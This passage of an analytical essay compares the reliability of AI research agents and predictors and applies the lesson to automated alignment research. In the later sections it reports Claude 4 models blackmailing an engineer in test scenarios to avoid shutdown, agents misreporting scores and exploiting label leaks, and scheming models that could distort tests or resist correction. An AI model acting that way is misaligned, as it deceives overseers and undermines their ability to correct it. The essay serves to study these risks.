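| GNoME | People | People | A physics calculation | 84% of those rechecked passed a better calculation | Unknown for most crystals |
| A-Lab | People | Software and robots | Software that read X-ray patterns | 36 of 57 targets, most of them similar to known compounds | After 3 months (critique) and 26 (correction) |
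| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | People | GPT-5 and robots | Measured protein | The best recipe held up in the companies' own re-tests | Within a round of tests |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | People named the field | The agent | An AI reviewer | 5 of 12 scores could be reproduced | When outsiders reran the code |
| Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs | People | People | Tests on cells | 4 of 8 worked in some cells | Within one experiment |
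| Kosmos | People | The agent | Outside scientists | 81 of 102 statements | When someone checked each statement |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | People | The agent | Lean, for under half of them | 719, as of mid-November | After one day, for the only known error |
| Anthropic's ten alignment failures | People | Agents | Benchmarks, then a hidden one | All 10 winning methods helped on the hidden benchmark | Within the study |

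People chose the problem, or at least the field, in every case, so that can't explain why some cases were more reliable than others. The survival figures count different things, such as residues, alerts and drugs, so they can't be used to rank the cases. Acceptable error rates also differ, since a drug search is doing well if half its candidates work, while a collection of proofs would be useless if half were wrong.

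### Autonomy and the strength of the check

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments to answer a question people have set, and updates its model from the results. The table below classifies systems at level 3 and above as autonomous, so GNoME and Co-Scientist don't qualify. In the table, a check is strong if it tests the claim itself, doesn't rely on the system's own judgment and rejects most false claims fairly soon.

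| | Strong check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|
| **Not autonomous** | AlphaFold2's structures; weather forecasts; Co-Scientist's drugs in cells | First Epic model; Covid-19 scan models; GNoME's claim to have discovered new materials |
| **Autonomous** | Proofs checked in Lean; recipes from optimising laboratories | A-Lab's "novel compounds"; papers by The AI Scientist |

Autonomous agents and predictive tools both have good and bad records, so autonomy doesn't separate the reliable cases from the unreliable ones. The strength of the check on each result separates them much better. That strength has to be judged for each claim rather than for a whole system. Tests on cells, for example, are a strong check on whether a drug affects those cells but a weak one on whether it would help a patient.

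Several of these weaknesses were visible before the results failed. Readers of the Covid-19 papers could see that most had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, and the A-Lab team knew how little data it had used to train its refinement program. This reduces the risk of circular reasoning, though it is still easy to call a check weak once its result has failed.

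Better evidence comes from testing the same agents under different checks. When Anthropic scored its agents on a single prompt injection benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to two others. When it scored them on several, the winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In the ScientistOne audit, five systems used the same language model, and only the one that checked every number against its logs had scores that could all be reproduced.

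In their review *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomy is harder to achieve when feedback about a system's errors is difficult to get or incomplete. They therefore accept claims of autonomy in mathematics but not in the natural sciences. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% report any method for checking novelty. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strong the checks were for most of these systems.

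### What a reviewer's approval is worth

The automated reviewer built for The AI Scientist shows what a weak check does to a collection of papers. Suppose a share g of all papers is good, and a reviewer wrongly passes a share f of the bad papers and wrongly rejects a share m of the good ones. Then:

share of passed papers that are good = g(1 − m) / [g(1 − m) + (1 − g)f]

Lu and colleagues measured f and m for their reviewer on papers from 2025, and give comparable figures for human reviewers. If 10 papers in every 100 are good, the results are:

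| | Automated reviewer (f = 52%, m = 17%) | Human reviewers (f = 17%, m = 52%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers passed, out of 10 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Bad papers passed, out of 90 | 46.8 | 15.3 |
| Share of passed papers that are good | 15% | 24% |

Approval by the automated reviewer raises the chance that a paper is good from 10% to only 15%. Human approval raises it to 24%, but human reviewers reject more than half of the good papers. The error rates come from conference decisions, so "good" here means accepted by a conference, and a good paper's claims may still be false.

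A simpler way to compare checks is to divide the share of good items that pass by the share of bad items that pass. This ratio is 1.6 for the automated reviewer and 2.8 for human reviewers. The first Epic sepsis model flagged 33% of hospital stays with sepsis and 17% of the rest, a ratio of 1.9. Lean passes almost no false proofs, so its ratio is very large, and a proof it accepts is almost certainly valid even if most attempts fail.

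Low ratios matter more when papers are easy to write. If agents produced so many weak papers that only 1% were good, 1.6% of the papers the automated reviewer passed would be good, compared with 2.8% of those human reviewers passed.

The choice of AI reviewer also makes a large difference. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave the papers an average of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.2. Human experts don't fully solve the problem if they see only the manuscript, because a paper can read well while misreporting its experiments. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts scored papers without knowing who wrote them and rated the agent's about level with papers from established conferences, but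 those scores reflect how the papers read.

### What autonomy adds

An agent can search for outputs that pass its checker, choose which runs to report and write its own account of them, while a predictor does none of these. For example, Anthropic's agents found accidental patterns that revealed the labels, and The AI Scientist reported scores from the wrong stage of its search.

Because the agent writes the account, a right answer may hide that it ignored its data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by removing or reversing the evidence for the expected answer. When the evidence was removed, agents said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the expected answer. When the evidence was reversed, agents followed it in 61% of runs. In another 30% they kept the original answer, and the benchmark still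 gave them credit for it.

People who use predictors also select favorable results and overstate them. They wrote the Covid-19 papers, let test data leak into training in hundreds of others, and announced GNoME's 2.2 million crystals as discoveries. An agent can do the same, but it can test many more hypotheses. If each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a person who tests five has a 23% chance of at least one false success, and an agent that tests 150 is almost certain to get one. Bisht and colleagues propose that agents register every hypothesis in a public database before testing it. Software could do this automatically, so the rule would be easier to enforce on agents than on people.

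There is thin evidence that more autonomy goes with weaker papers. Bianchi and colleagues' figures imply that their conference accepted about 12% of the papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage, and about 21% of the rest. The first group had only 59 papers, so the gap could be due to chance. Authors also chose how much to rely on AI and reported it themselves, so the conference was not a controlled study, although Bisht and colleagues appear to cite it as one.

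Predictors have a different weakness. Under distribution shift, they can be wrong without warning. The first Epic model kept producing scores in hospitals where it worked badly, and nothing in the scores revealed this. An agent could in principle notice such a problem and investigate. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which an agent found and corrected a measurement failure partway through, then correctly concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target.

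### An agent that used predictors as tools

Agents and predictors also work together. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. People picked the targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to running such a project. Claude then chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source programs that design proteins and predict their structures, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

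The study removed most of an agent's opportunities to mislead. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one or how Claude had ranked it. The paper reports every design, including the failures. Claude saw no laboratory results while it worked, so it couldn't optimize its designs against them. Of 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49% did.

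Claude mostly ranked the designs by the structure predictors' confidence, and its ranking was no better than theirs. Claude's ranking scored 0.48 on a measure where random order would score 0.35. A recalculated predictor score reached 0.52, where random order would score 0.31. The ranking therefore got its reliability from the predictors, while the agent supplied labour and some of the expertise that such a project needs.

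The agent also inherited the predictors' errors. In laboratory tests, none of its 90 designs targeting MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, while 54 of its 90 designs targeting VEGF-A, a human growth factor, did bind. The predictors had given the MBP designs only slightly lower scores than the VEGF-A designs.

### Other explanations

Developers choose tasks that are easy to check, so the reliable systems may simply have had easier tasks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Ginkgo had their system make a green fluorescent protein because it gives a fast, unambiguous signal, whereas designing "the optimal experiment" has no right answer. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how agents perform on vaguer problems. But a task that is easy to check can still be very hard. For example, VP ≠ VNP had been open for decades, yet Lean could check its proof. Task choice is a serious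 objection to any claim about agents in general, but it largely supports the view that being able to check results matters.

The age of the models explains part of the record too. The worst paper-writing results came from 2024 models, and newer models invent data less often. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its agent writes papers good enough to be accepted at leading AI conferences, which earlier systems couldn't do. However, Fei and colleagues found unsupported conclusions about as often with the strongest models they tested as with the weakest. Age also can't explain why AlphaFold2, from 2020, has a better record than most agents from 2026.

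AlphaFold2 and the weather models had plenty of training data, but the published record gives research agents much less information about failure to learn from. In work cited by Bisht and colleagues, Raccuglia and colleagues built a model that learned from unpublished failed syntheses and then chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. It is hard to tell how much of the predictive tools' reliability comes from training data and how much from good checks, because the same archive of measured structures or past weather supplies both the training data and the test. Kosmos partly separates the two, because the same system, with the same training, was much more accurate in its data analyses than in its interpretations, which are harder to check.

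Publicity distorts the record in both directions. Chemists examined the A-Lab within months because *Nature* had published it, while many less publicized claims have never had an outside test. Announcements also tend to be more favorable than papers. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's binders, wrote that Claude surpassed the hit rates in all of its earlier design competitions on the same targets. According to Shanehsazzadeh's paper, Claude did so for four of the six competitions, and the comparison isn't a controlled benchmark, partly because Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of them.

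So few cases can't rule out any of these explanations, and the model's quality clearly matters. But the strength of the check explains more of the pattern than autonomy does, especially where the same agents did better or worse under different checks.

### Checking as the bottleneck

If reliability depends mainly on checking, the capacity for checking limits how much agents can contribute. Google DeepMind argues in *Conjecture Machines* that this is already happening, because agents have made ideas much easier to generate while physical tests are as slow as before. It recommends more public money for experimental facilities and automated laboratories, though it concedes that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields.

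In a catalyst search described by Möller and colleagues, people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent needed about one hour and the experiments ran twice as fast. But the human experts tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two runs with a language model. The model also made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

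More proposals don't necessarily mean more variety. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to propose follow-ups to published papers and measured how many of the proposals were effectively distinct. In materials science, ten proposals from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6, so testing all ten would be a poor use of scarce laboratory time.

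Good predictors can ease the shortage by showing which ideas to test first. If the laboratories had tested only Claude's top five designs from each list of 30, they would have done a sixth of the work and still found a binder for 13 of the 14 targets that yielded any. This works only when laboratory tests have validated the ranking, as they have for Claude's ranking of binders. There is no comparable evidence for Co-Scientist's tournament ratings.

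In mathematics, the shortage is instead in people's capacity to understand proofs. Lean can check proofs about as fast as agents write them, but Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" because people can't absorb them that fast.

### Has anyone run a fair comparison?

Several groups have compared a language model with a statistical optimiser on the same search. The results conflict:

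| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* | Finding genes and molecules with a desired effect | Statistical methods usually won |
| MacKnight and Regio (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* | Choosing conditions in six sets of chemical reactions | The language model won |
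| *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) | Adapting neural networks, with 20 trials | The language model won |
| Qin and colleagues (2026) | Matching dye mixtures | The language model won, with one run per target |

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet either the true results of its gene experiments or the same results in scrambled order. It found about 53 useful genes on average with the true results and 54 with the scrambled ones, so it was relying on what it already knew, not learning from the experiments. They also compared language models with statistical methods on genes, but they used two small open models, so the comparison is a poor guide to current agents. A year later, *Prior or Feedback?* found that its model's choices did respond to results.

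Two sources compare agents with people at protein design. thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context* reports on a hackathon where agents and people designed binders for the protein TREM2. Twelve of the agents' 35 designs bound (34%), as did 25 of the people's 65 (38%), a difference well within chance. Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench* gives agents 76 protein-design tasks and 17 tools. The best agents scored higher than a program that always runs the same steps (54.5) but lower than a human expert (61.7).

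All of these studies compare who finds the better result when everyone faces the same check. None appears to have varied both autonomy and the strength of the check, which would be necessary to separate their effects on reliability. Binder design would suit an experiment that does, because outside laboratories can measure whether the designs bind. Researchers in one group would use predictors and make every decision themselves, and agents in the other group would run the same predictors. Half of each group would have to satisfy a strong check as they worked, and the other half only an AI reviewer. All participants would have the same targets and budget, and would register their claims in advance. Blinded laboratories would then test every claim, including any that a participant wanted to leave out.

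Each condition would need repeated runs, because on the hardest tasks that Ríos-García and colleagues set, an agent's chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. The test would also need about 520 independent designs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 27% and 35%. The true number would be higher, because some targets are far easier to bind than others and so the designs wouldn't all be independent.

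## What carries over to alignment research

In other sciences, reliability depended more on how well results could be checked than on whether a predictive tool or an agent produced them. This lesson applies unevenly to alignment research, because some parts of the field have a numerical score to check results against and others have little more than expert opinion.

### How people check alignment work

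In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number that anyone can check. Ordinary empirical science takes more judgment, but further experiments can correct a bad interpretation. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people argue their way to a view, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging empirical science but a weak one of judging conceptual research.

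Cotton-Barratt divides research into experiments, conceptual work and direct work on particular systems. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of running alignment experiments. An agent may therefore become good at raising a safety score long before anyone can trust it to design the benchmark.

Each kind of work has a rough counterpart in the sciences:

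| Alignment work | Main check | Closest scientific case |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a safety score | A scoring program | Laboratories that optimise a measured quantity |
| Experiments on how models behave | Reruns and further experiments | Machine-learning papers written by agents |
| Conceptual work, including the choice of scores | People's judgment | Co-Scientist's tournament, before any laboratory test |
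| Direct work on a particular model | Audits, then experience in use | The first Epic sepsis model |

An agent that raises a safety score works much like one that improves a recipe, but the safety score measures its goal less directly. Ginkgo wanted cheap protein and could measure its cost, whereas a safety benchmark uses a few hundred questions to represent everything a model might do. The dye experiment at Livermore is a closer match, because the right readings didn't guarantee the right colour. Proofs checked in Lean are a poor match, because a theorem about all whole numbers covers every case, while a benchmark covers only the questions in it.

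Alignment experiments on models are machine-learning research, so the audits of papers by The AI Scientist and similar agents apply almost directly. Agents will probably attribute some results to the wrong run and draw conclusions that their own data contradict. Outsiders can at least rerun the code, which is usually quicker than growing cells or making crystals. Carlsmith warns that this advantage would shrink if researchers had to train large models from scratch to test their ideas.

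Conceptual work has the weakest counterpart in science. Co-Scientist's tournament also ranked ideas by argument alone, but biologists could then test the winning ideas on cells. Nobody can test an argument about a model that doesn't exist yet in this way. Direct work resembles developing a medical product, where a good score in the developer's own evaluation may not hold up elsewhere. Anthropic has reported an example of this from its own training.

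### Training on cases like the test

In some fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

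But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These look very different from the test, where the AI faces the dilemma and can act. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it gave the best overall result on the audit. Comparing the two datasets by test score alone would have shown little difference between the models.

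Training on cases like the test also makes the test less useful for finding problems. CASP's organisers could replace their proteins every two years, but new scenarios that represent everything a model might face are harder to invent. Cotton-Barratt describes a worse possibility, in which researchers are better at choosing sound training methods than at measuring the results. In that case, researchers who pursue the best score could produce a less aligned model than if they had followed their best judgment.

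Anthropic found this problem because it had a second measure. Chen and colleagues similarly kept a hidden benchmark in their study of ten alignment failures. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their audits cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations.

### False assurance without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider what happens if agents also take over the harder judgments. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They assume that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people to estimate the probability that the next generation is safe in this sense. Their argument has five premises:

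1. Developers need a safety assessment that is calibrated as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment errs systematically. Researchers have to decide what a test implies about behaviour elsewhere, for example, and how to combine results that rest on the same assumptions.
3. Human approval is therefore a poor guide to whether agents have done these tasks well. Training agents to win approval also favours errors that reviewers don't notice.
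4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to find than people's. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, share weights and training data, and produce more work than people can review carefully.
5. Other sciences correct many errors by trial and error. In alignment, developers could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its assessment.

They conclude that research could pass extensive human review and indicate that a model is safe, yet still be catastrophically wrong, even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

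An agent might, for example, make the unfamiliar mistake of naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model it is testing. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

To see how shared errors affect an assessment, suppose ten papers each report that a new model isn't scheming. Before reading them, researchers put the probability of scheming at 20%. A safe model passes each paper's test every time, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The probability that the model is scheming then falls to about 0.024%.

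Now suppose all ten tests depend on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. The calculation becomes:

chance that a scheming model passes all ten = 0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰ = 0.101

probability of scheming = (0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) = 2.5%

The risk is about 100 times higher than in the first calculation, although every paper reported its results correctly. Another thousand papers of the same kind would reduce it only to 2.4%, while one more paper that didn't depend on the assumption would halve it to 1.2%.

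Researchers who know that agents make mistakes could give their papers less weight. The mistakes would then mainly slow progress rather than create false confidence. But giving every paper less weight doesn't correct for shared errors. To do that, researchers need to know which assumptions the papers share. If they counted the ten papers as five independent ones, they would put the risk at 0.8%, which is still too low. If they counted thirty such papers as fifteen, their estimate would fall below 0.001%, while the true figure would still be 2.4%.

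Using several different models as researchers might help, but perhaps not much, since Bisht and colleagues found that different models often propose similar ideas.

### Using agents to improve the checks

The best reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that agents can help build better checks. Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate automated experiments reasonably well. Agents could then run many experiments on how to supervise harder work. They could test whether people judge a complex argument better when an AI breaks it into parts, or when two AIs debate it. They could also work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might show whether a model deserves trust where people can't check its output.

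Some of these experiments can have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers would give the non-experts AI help and see whether their judgments moved closer to the experts'. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, so that the results can't be in its training data.

Researchers could also plant errors and see who finds them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a blind test in which safety researchers would receive faulty work from an AI. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form but that something similar might. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to evaluate auditing techniques. Planted faults provide the ground truth that alignment research usually lacks, but a technique that finds them may miss faults that arise naturally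 in training.

This reply works better for errors in individual pieces of research than for combining many results into one assessment, because current methods for supervising complex work don't handle shared uncertainty properly, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly a conceptual project. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build trustworthy AI researchers at the level of top human experts, but he doesn't rule out that larger conceptual advances will be needed.

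### The case for a predictor

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding some of these problems with Scientist AI, a predictor without goals. It would learn to explain data rather than to please reviewers, which would remove one source of hidden errors. It would also distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so a popular claim in its training data wouldn't automatically count as fact.

Scientist AI would weigh rival theories by their probabilities, so in the ten-paper example it should keep the 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and arrive at 2.5%. It would do so only if it had included that possibility among its theories and assigned it roughly the right probability.

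The same probabilities can help people choose experiments. Anthropic, for example, wanted to know whether Claude's blackmail came from a gap in its safety training or from something in its training that encouraged bad behaviour. Suppose a predictor considers these two theories equally likely and compares two possible experiments. For each experiment, the expected information gain is:

gain = H(average of the two predictions) − average of the two H values

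H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the theories give a result probabilities of 10% and 90% in one experiment, its expected gain is 0.53 bits. If they give 50% and 60% in another, its expected gain is only 0.007 bits. People should run the first experiment if the costs are similar. The predictor can recommend it without taking action.

It is hard to know whether to trust a predictor's probabilities on alignment questions. AlphaFold2 had the Protein Data Bank to learn from and CASP to test it, but alignment research has no archive of superintelligent systems labelled "safe" and "unsafe". Researchers can collect results from weaker models, but applying them to much stronger ones involves a severe distribution shift. A predictor with a record of accurate rain forecasts may still be poorly calibrated on questions about superintelligence.

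Bengio and colleagues rely partly on their system's design to justify trusting it. They say the training objective has a single best solution, which the system approaches as it gets more computing power. But a real system only approximates that solution. People could measure AlphaFold2's error, but they would have to judge this system's approximation on questions whose answers they don't know.

A predictor can also affect the world through the people who use it. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That is less helpful for research advice, since people want to act on the advice. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents, and propose a second copy as a safeguard. However, the second copy may miss errors it shares with the first.

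### Forecasting the results of AI experiments

The closest existing tools are language models that predict the results of AI experiments. For this task, researchers have an archive of thousands of published results. They can also test a model on results published after its training data ends.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from conference papers would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The training set had 6,000 pairs, and the model could also use a tool that searched older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

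They also compared it with 25 experts on 45 pairs from five topics, one of which was alignment. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). That difference could be due to chance, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgment. On unpublished ideas, which could not have been in the model's training data, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. This is probably a better guide than 77% to its accuracy on new research, although the test covered only 35 ideas.

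Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random would have scored 25% under this rule. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training, although they report that untrained models did no better than guessing.

Newer models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict how 269 changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, with an R² of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect fit). Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it rated highest would achieve about 70% of the gain available from the best idea. But all five models underestimated large effects, and accuracy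 varied widely between tasks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers decide what to run first but can't replace the experiments.

An archive of earlier results helps here too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experimental records. Knowledge from past experiments made models considerably better at ranking new experiments in the same setting, and some of that knowledge carried over to other settings. Alignment researchers could build a similar archive if they published their failed experiments as well as their successful ones.

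However, two studies suggest that the benefits may be smaller in alignment. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) used forecasts to decide which training runs to continue. This saved at least a third of the training budget for models trained from scratch, but brought no improvement for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training where much alignment work happens.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments while a separate agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts could still see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. But alignment researchers often have to work without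 a clear score, so the result is worth testing on a larger scale.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster that tries to predict whether training on a particular dataset will make a model more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. An AI reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how the model being trained behaved beforehand.

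When tested on new datasets and on stronger models than those it had learned from, the forecaster achieved an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best directly prompted language model. Its Brier score was 0.134. Always predicting the average probability of failure, about 22%, would have scored 0.17, so the forecasts were informative but left much of the uncertainty unresolved.

The forecaster's ground truth is also weaker than AlphaFold2's. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model acts in an open conversation. When they used the forecaster to remove suspicious training examples, models usually answered these questions better but showed little improvement in a separate audit of their behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, too, a better score didn't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere.

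### Where the other sciences offer no guide

An AI might recognise a test and change its behaviour, a problem with no real equivalent in the scientific cases. A protein has the same structure whether or not it is in a contest. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI could distort the evidence from behavioural tests and perhaps, if capable enough, from tools that examine its internal workings. Even without scheming, small details of a test can affect an AI's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of Anthropic's scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

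In alignment research, the researcher and the subject may also share the same flaws. The A-Lab didn't have this problem, because its software could misread crystals but wasn't studying other software. In Anthropic's second study, Claude models did both the research and much of the checking. If a model had learned a mistaken idea of honesty, copies of it could design the test, pass it and approve the results. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this could continue as each generation of models helps to assess the next. A separately trained predictor might reduce the risk, but not if it learned the same mistake from the same data.

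The third difference is whether people can still correct a fault they discover late. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for years before an outside test exposed its faults. The delay may have harmed patients, but doctors could still change the model or stop using it. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI might prevent people from correcting it.

Researchers can still use some trial and error with current models. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in Claude 4, tested several explanations and changed its training before models were capable enough for such behaviour to be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues note that today's misaligned models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways. Researchers can therefore check their methods on these models fairly reliably, but they can't yet tell whether those methods will work on models more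 capable than people.
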